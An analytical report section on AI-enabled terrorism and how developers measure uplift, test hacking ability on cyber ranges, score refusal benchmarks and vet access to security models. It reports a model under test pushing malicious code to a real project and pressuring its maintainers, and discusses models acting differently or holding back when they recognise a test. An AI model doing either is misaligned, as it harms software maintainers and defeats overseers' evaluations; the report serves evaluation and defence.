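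Mass-casualty weapons and conventional attacks call for different protections. A developer can justify blocking some legitimate biology questions to prevent a very rare catastrophe. But blocking every question about chemicals, vehicles or public buildings to prevent conventional attacks would annoy many people and probably stop few attackers.

### Does AI change terrorism?

Glazzard and colleagues make the sceptical case most fully. They begin with affordances, the things a tool lets someone do whether or not its designer intended them. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that a cheap Swiss timer, made to remind drivers when their parking would expire, worked well in bombs. Terrorists tend to innovate with cheap, reliable, ordinary objects like this, and seldom with cutting-edge science.

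One analysis draws on two existing checklists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists, and assesses AI by its capability, availability and effect. It acknowledges that AI is widely available and speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but finds little evidence that AI gives terrorists new abilities. It concludes that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do.

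Sceptics of the threat also point to earlier warnings. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair warned of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. In 2009, Barack Obama warned of terrorists attacking with "a few key strokes on the computer", but no one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers killed people with knives and vehicles. The sceptics argue that time spent on imagined catastrophes is taken from other counterterrorism work.

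This history of false alarms is a good reason to be modest about predictions, but it does not show that the next warning is false. Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the two checklists empirically. They also cite an observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, which Juelich's interviews contradicted two months later. Her findings fit their main argument better, since the fighters she interviewed mostly described doing familiar things more easily.

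Hadley agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but draws a more worrying conclusion. He replies that if terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, then an open-weight model with its guardrails removed suits them very well, especially because they can run it on their own hardware, where no provider can watch them. His organisation's benchmark found that such models complied with almost every harmful request.

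Hadley is right about availability, but his argument is weaker on capability. A model small enough to run on a home computer will usually contain less knowledge than the largest ones, which most attackers would have to rent from a provider. Small models keep improving, so attackers who use them will give up less each year. The cases described here mostly involve well-known chatbots, but this is weak evidence of what terrorists prefer, because misuse of downloaded models is so rarely discovered.

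Byman and Subrahmanian are closer to the sceptics. They expect the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with less skilled attackers becoming modestly more competent. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, so most groups have little reason to risk trying something new. Their brief quotes the article by Glazzard and colleagues, so the two assessments are not wholly independent. But Byman and Subrahmanian give more weight to small improvements than Glazzard and colleagues do, and they want models independently tested for chemical and biological risks.

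The two sides disagree less about current attacks than the argument over "transformation" suggests. In the invented example above, a rise in the success rate from 20% to 25% is only an efficiency gain, but it would still mean more deaths. A developer that accepts the sceptical case should therefore still refuse to help plan a bombing. The disagreement matters more for budgets, because money spent on preventing a biological attack can't also be spent on investigating threats from ordinary users.

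### Predictions about a first major attack

In October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard tried to make the debate about future attacks easier to settle with a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. Juelich co-wrote the study, so it should not count as separate confirmation of her fieldwork.

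In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings both fell far below Casper's thresholds.

He predicted that the attackers would probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. In his view, the developer's decisive mistake would be to publish the weights of a dangerous model or to offer it as a service without adequate protection. Distributors could make either mistake worse, for example if a model repository hosted copies without guardrails or an inference provider rented them out without checking its customers. A government could contribute by letting companies decide how much testing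 is enough.

Investigators could check part of this prediction fairly easily, since they can count casualties, estimate damage and often identify the model from devices or account records. It is harder to establish that an attack was "AI-enabled" because, as with "linked" in the tracker, someone would have to show that the model gave real help. A car bomb planned with a chatbot could also pass the casualty threshold without testing the study's predictions, which cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

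"Poorly safeguarded" is the vaguest part of the prediction. After a disaster, almost any closed model that helped the attackers will look poorly safeguarded, so a case involving a closed model could almost never disprove the prediction. Casper and colleagues could avoid this by having outside testers rate each major model's safeguards now and publish the ratings. If terrorists then carried out a major attack using a closed model whose safeguards had been rated highly, the prediction would be wrong.

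## Testing how much a model would help an attacker

A developer can measure uplift by experiment before it releases a model. Testers give one group the model and a similar group only the resources they would have had anyway, then set both groups the same task. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. For tasks that a model can now attempt alone, such as breaking into a computer network, testers can see how far it gets.

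### Setting up the test

Testers start by specifying an attacker and a task, because "Could this model help a terrorist?" is too vague to test. They might ask instead whether the model could help a student with almost no laboratory experience, working alone for eight weeks, to produce a harmless virus. The attacker's skill matters as much as the task, because a model that explains basic laboratory technique may help a novice a great deal but a trained virologist hardly at all.

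Next, developers choose the baseline, which is what the attacker could use without the new model. Comparing the new model with a search engine shows how much it helps someone who would otherwise have no AI. Comparing it with the best older model shows the marginal risk of this release. Developers need both comparisons because if they only compared each model with the previous one, they could find a small marginal risk every time while the total help to attackers grew large.

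The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. They switch off the safeguards, because a refusal can be mistaken for inability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) scored every refusal as zero when they ran models alone on one set of virology problems, so a model that could answer but refused got the same mark as one that couldn't answer. Testers should also give the model suitable tools, plenty of computing time and several attempts, as a determined attacker would. A developer that plans to publish the weights can also retrain the model for harm, since some of the people who download it may do the same.

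A capable model with its safeguards off can do harm even when no attacker is using it. In July 2026, a model under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainers into accepting it. CyberScoop reported that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers, which it described as standard in its hacking tests. Testers should disconnect the model from the internet if they don't need the connection, and otherwise limit what the model can reach.

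Testers then turn to the version that customers will use, with its safeguards on. OpenAI keeps a set of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its guardrails) that ask for help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much better at hacking, so a single score combining ability and willingness to help would have hidden that the first rose while the second fell. Astra still did not refuse about one in twelve of the requests, and attackers will invent jailbreaks that are not in OpenAI's set. The ability test shows how much damage those failures could do if nothing else stopped them.

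### Calculating uplift

Testers can express uplift as the difference between two success rates or as their ratio. Suppose 5% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine and 15% complete it with a model. The difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 3. If 200 novices tried, 30 would succeed instead of 10.

The ratio between two success rates and the difference between them can each mislead when reported alone. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% has a ratio of 3, but among 200 people it would add less than one success on average. A rise from 50% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.2 but would add 20 successes.

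Suppose the developer tests the first model on 40 novices, 20 with it and 20 without. The true success rates are still 5% without the model and 15% with it, so on average one person succeeds without it and three succeed with it. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. In about one in five such trials, the group with the model would do no better than the group without it. Only about 9% of trials would reach the usual 5% standard of statistical significance.

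A developer that ran this trial would probably report "no significant uplift" for a model that triples an attacker's chances. The trial would need more than 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

The developer can avoid this mistake by deciding before the trial how much uplift it considers unacceptable. After the trial, it should calculate a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data. If that range includes the unacceptable amount, the trial has not shown that the model is safe, whatever the headline result.

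### Biology: novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial of this kind had the same problem, even with 153 participants. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

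The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Staff taught safety but no techniques, so participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

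The main measure that Hong and colleagues had registered in advance was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these tasks imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models completed all three, compared with five people without them.

| Result | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
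|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.1 |
| Core tasks, as forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 points | 2.3 |
| Core tasks, as observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Growing cells only, as observed | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 points | 1.25 |

The observed ratio of 0.79 is only weak reassurance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with a model that cuts success by three-quarters or one that multiplies it by more than two and a half. The researchers had recruited enough people for the success rates they expected, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

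Other measures lean towards a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks in the trial, and those who grew cells successfully did so about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and at 21 of them, more people with models than without reached the step. These 21 results are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

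Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered measure. It still suggests that those models were unlikely to increase those users' success fivefold or tenfold.

Those users may not have got the best out of the models. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so telling people to ask more questions might not have helped. A terrorist who had spent months learning to work with a model might do better, but the trial cannot show how much better.

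### Biology: novices at a computer

Models helped far more in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used computer-based biology problems, some of them relevant to weapons. The researchers compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems that took up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Experts working without models had scores on four of the eight sets, and the assisted novices beat them on three of those four. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

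The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results of 1.4 and 4.16. A model can directly supply the answer to a written problem, but it can't hold a pipette or notice that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. The two studies used models of roughly the same age, so newer technology does not explain the gap. The participants also differed, as some in the computer study had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. That study had only 57 participants, and they knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

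A score on written problems doesn't measure whether an attacker would succeed in making a weapon, because an attacker who plans one stage four times as accurately may still fail at another. Testers can use written problems to find which stages a model might help with, then focus laboratory tests on those.

Novices also made poor use of the models on computer-based tasks. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices must have overlooked or rejected some good advice. A developer that measured only the assisted novices would have underestimated what the models could do. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards, so refusals were probably not the main obstacle.

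Before these two studies, most hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer. Anthropic's own small trials suggested that Claude Opus 4 gave notable help with planning to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections. A small trial that finds a large effect can justify such precautions, even though the estimate may be too high, but a developer learns very little from one that finds no effect.

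Both studies used models from mid-2025, which are already old by the standards of the field, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Neither study had a group using older models, so neither can show how much risk a new release adds. A developer would have to run a new trial to measure this for a model released today.

### Hacking: Kimi K3

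Hacking is easier to test than biology because the model can do the work itself. Testers place it in a cyber range, a simulated network where it can try attacks safely. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used this range to test Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking, reached step 11.

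The comparison with GLM-5.2 is the better guide to the marginal risk of publishing K3's weights, because criminals could already download GLM-5.2. By that comparison, publishing them gave anyone who could run K3 about six more steps.

The average also doesn't show that K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable US models did so in six and seven out of ten. An attacker needs only one success, and if each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, ten attempts would give him about a 65% chance of at least one. On a real network, though, the failures might alert somebody. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

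The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses to run code from web pages. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

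UK AISI and CAISI switched off safeguards around the US models to measure their full ability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its lower scores probably reflect less skill rather than caution. But the assessment was quick, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also capped each attempt on the range at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and an attacker with more money could let the model run for longer.

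### Hacking: Zero Energy

The Last Ones is weakly defended and contains a route that its designers planted for the attacker to find. The next challenge, Zero Energy, has stronger protections and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

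The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. The testers gave it this goal and no further guidance.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the UK's hardest cyber test (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached its "Critical" capability threshold for hacking. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger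 protections.

The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. These costs would hardly limit an attacker who could use such a model without safeguards. The models also went beyond running standard hacking tools by forming theories about how the defences worked, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing tools as they went. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

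AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result measures ability and not what a customer could get them to do. Several conditions also made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run real network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to an intrusion.
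- One set of Windows security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. Real companies have careless employees and forgotten old systems, which attackers often exploit, and Zero Energy had neither. AISI also thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Nobody can combine these effects into an estimate of how often the models would succeed against a particular company.

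The lack of defenders is probably the most important gap. A security team that noticed an intruder in the third hour could stop the attack long before the fifteenth. Testers could measure this by running the same range with a defending team, recording how often the team detects the model, and ending the run when it does. For now, Zero Energy shows that the models can find a way through strong defences when nobody is responding to the attack. That may be a fairly realistic test for the many small organisations that have no one watching their networks at night.

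Neither range strictly measures uplift, because no human attackers took part, with or without a model. The model's own success rate is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker with no hacking skill would gain, but it may be a poor estimate for a skilled team, which might break in without the model and gain mainly speed from using it.

A range also stops being useful for comparison once models always win. Zero Energy can no longer show whether OpenAI's next model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Tests with several levels of difficulty stay useful for longer. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, so the test can still measure improvement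 in later models. The levels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

### Willingness to help terrorists

Testing whether a model will help an attacker requires only requests that it should refuse, not a laboratory or a simulated network. Tech Against Terrorism ran such a test in 2026 as the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, grading nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed). The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism listed in the organization's catalogue.

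The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. Counting those warnings as refusals would have raised the refusal rate to 72%, so interpreting a refusal rate requires knowing how the testers defined a refusal.

Two of the 27 models were altered copies with their guardrails removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model received about the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61% of the time.

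Tech Against Terrorism worded its requests with an openly harmful purpose, no stated purpose, or a benign purpose. Compliance was 17% when the purpose was harmful and 42% when it was benign, although the technical content was the same. A developer that wants to help real researchers therefore needs more than a stated purpose to decide whom to help.

Some of the answers to benign requests might have been appropriate for a genuine researcher. The pilot counted every answer as a failure, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Adding similar but harmless requests would show how much a model's caution hinders legitimate users.

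The guardrails were also uneven. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of requests in some other areas, including operational security. Developers seem to have prepared for the most obvious questions. This supports Juelich's complaint that developers pay too little attention to what terrorists already do with AI.

A model that agrees to help may still give useless advice, so testers need to score compliance and uplift separately. Tech Against Terrorism ran web searches equivalent to the requests it gave the models, then graded how much the models' responses added to the search results. About a third of responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than public sources, and nine of those fifteen gave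 accurate instructions that someone could act on. Asking more questions gives each model more chances to produce such an answer, so later, larger rounds of the benchmark could turn up more such models even if none had become less safe.

Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Each model gave only about 90 responses, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way and the order of models with similar scores means little. Falcon3's result shows that a developer can train an open-weight model to refuse well, but it doesn't show that copies modified by other people will still refuse.

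Each request in the pilot was a single question with no follow-up. A real attacker can rephrase a refused question or build up to it over a long conversation, so the pilot probably underestimates what someone as persistent as the GAO's investigators could obtain. But single questions also don't test some protections, such as a hosted service that may suspend an account after several suspicious requests. Single questions are a cheap way to compare many models, but a developer judging its own service should also pay skilled people to spend days trying to misuse it.

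### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It might refuse a request that it would have answered for a customer, which makes its guardrails look stronger than they are. It might also hold back in a test of ability and so appear less dangerous than it is. Test material is often easy to recognize, for example because it includes a company network with no employees or a user who openly says he wants to hurt people.

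AISI ran into this problem when it replayed the July 2026 incident with newer Claude models. The newer models attacked less often than the original model, but their output also described the situation as a test more often. AISI can't tell from the number of attacks whether the models have really improved or attacked less because they treated the replay as a test.

Testers can check the reasoning that many models write out before answering for signs that the model recognizes the test. They can also run the same test in an obviously artificial form and a realistic one, and compare the results. In ability tests, they can fine-tune the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then rises by more than such brief training could explain, it was probably holding back before.

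After release, the developer can compare how often the model refuses test requests with how often it refuses similar requests from real customers. If, for example, the model refused 90% of the test requests but only 60% of the real ones, the developer should rely on the lower figure and tighten its other safeguards.

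## Deciding who may use a hosted model

After testing what a model can do, its developer must decide how much of that ability to offer the public and whether to trust some customers with more. The largest developers settle part of this in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and list the protections a model needs once it reaches one. It is easier to set strict rules early than after a dangerous model is finished, when the company has already spent heavily on it and customers are waiting.

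### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

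OpenAI requires a model's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, because it could do damage before any customer uses it.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold, which the company calls a critical capability level, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for cyberattacks. Before general release of a model that reached either threshold, the company had to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk was acceptable, and get a governance body to approve it. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons. Models that crossed it required stronger protection against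 both misuse and theft of their weights. For hacking, Anthropic committed only to further investigation.

The developer must decide which test scores satisfy words like "meaningful" and "significantly". OpenAI used four tests to judge whether GPT-6 Astra was High in biology, and mostly set the passing score at the level of a strong human expert.

| Biology test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
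|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High. It passed the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Counting them this way probably overstates what the model knows, but that is safer than understating it, since an attacker may find a way past the refusals.

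The Critical thresholds in biology are much less certain. OpenAI set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four tests, though on one it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. A slightly more cautious panel might have set that threshold low enough for Astra to reach it.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

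The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke the defences of an operating system within 12 hours.

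Someone who read the definition literally could dispute the rating, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and the outside testers at Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, and AISI's Zero Energy result later supported it. Rating the model too high would have caused some delay and annoyed many customers, which is much better than rating it too low.

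OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI therefore judged for itself whether the model it wanted to sell was safe. Government review before release is a separate matter.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with different terms for different users. General users got the model with its full safeguards, which block large-scale searches for flaws and attempts to build multi-step attacks. For accounts OpenAI judged to be higher risk, the model also refused most dual-use security requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Other approved defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak.

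Daybreak has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research. Approval made a large difference in OpenAI's tests. When asked to prove that a flaw was real by producing an exploit (a working attack on it), Astra completed 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised simulated attacks, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

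The model is the same in both cases, so preventing misuse in this kind of work depends mainly on checking the customer. A criminal who got an approved account would gain a great deal.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release. Instead, through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

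Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including more from the power, water and healthcare sectors. Anthropic picked organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

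In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough to make Mythos-level abilities available to everyone. One week later, it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. The release can be reconciled with the statement because Fable 5's classifiers blocked hacking help very broadly instead of trying to separate good uses from bad, but outsiders could reasonably have asked what had changed in a week.

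### What applicants must prove

Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered three tiers of vetted access for security work, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Glasswing's members moved to the highest tier.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
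| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Vetting starts with an identity check, in which an individual must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also uses Persona and looks at signals such as the condition of the applicant's device.

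Anthropic next checks whether the applicant does security work. A firm that wants Red Team Access can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Purpose is harder to establish, because a simulated attack looks just like a real one and differs only in that the target's owner agreed to it. In-house red teams, which attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses, must therefore confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the applicant owns or has permission to test.

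Some genuine applicants can still be refused access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that a government could compel access, and says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

After approval, Anthropic normally keeps records of members' use to look for abuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the extra abilities until it is back under the limit. Members of the two higher tiers also need a login method that a fake sign-in page cannot capture.

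Developers take a similar approach to biology. OpenAI gives vetted research organisations access to some riskier answers, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a separate verification programme for life scientists.

### How vetting fails

Forged documents are the obvious weakness of identity checks. The scam network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports, which is a good reason to require the physical document and a live selfie. A fake company may be harder to spot. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference. A patient criminal group could assemble most of this, or buy a small firm that already had it. The reviewer should phone the client and ask the certifying body about the testers, because the client reference and the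 certifications are the hardest parts to fake.

A genuine customer might also resell access. User limits and company-controlled devices make it harder to share logins, but they do little to stop a customer from typing in other people's requests. Anthropic requires separate approval for work done on behalf of clients. It could also watch for customers who suddenly start testing systems unrelated to the work described in their application.

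Insiders are harder still to screen out. If a programme covers 1,000 organisations with 20 users each, and one user in 5,000 would misuse their access, the programme will have approved four such people. Anthropic asks organisations in the higher tiers to attest that they run background checks, so it relies on their word, and a background check finds only people who already have a record. Skilled insiders would gain less from the model than novices would, but they know which systems are worth attacking.

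Criminals can also steal a vetted customer's access. OpenAI plans for trusted accounts being compromised, and criminals have already launched attacks with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A vetted customer's key would be far more useful to them than an ordinary customer's.

Monitoring is the main protection once any of these checks has failed, so one exception in Anthropic's rules looks risky. Organisations that were already exempt from data retention for its strongest models can keep that exemption within the programme for internal use. They may have good privacy reasons, but if one of their employees misuses the model, Anthropic will have fewer records to investigate.

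### The withdrawal of Fable 5

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the US Department of Commerce issued the export control directive that took Fable 5 offline on June 12, 2026. The directive also covered Mythos 5 and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by shutting down both models for everyone, which the directive did not require, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.

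Mythos 5's vetted partners therefore lost access too. This was strange, because the reported problem was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. It argued that new releases would more or less stop if every developer had to recall a model over a jailbreak this narrow.

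That argument is fairly strong, since no developer has shown that its model resists every jailbreak. But the detailed account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which was not neutral, and officials may have known things they could not put in a letter. The order was blunt, but it is hard to say whether it was justified.

Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations that the government had approved. The law firm briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls seem sensible for a small vetted programme, and they might have kept some partners online in June. Collecting the nationality of everyone who uses a public chatbot would be much more intrusive.

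### Is the head start worth it?

A head start helps only if defenders fix the flaws before attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without protections against misuse. It also said that checking, reporting and patching flaws now took longer than finding them.

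Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that used a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. At that pace, fixing 10,000 would take about 14 weeks, well inside the window. This estimate is probably optimistic, because companies patching their own code can move faster than volunteers who maintain free software, and users aren't protected until they install the patches.

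Giving about 200 organisations early access through Glasswing still looks worthwhile, because so many others depend on their code. A small hospital benefits from a safer browser even if it never uses Mythos, though the browser won't fix the hospital's own badly configured network. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing reached perhaps one in a thousand.

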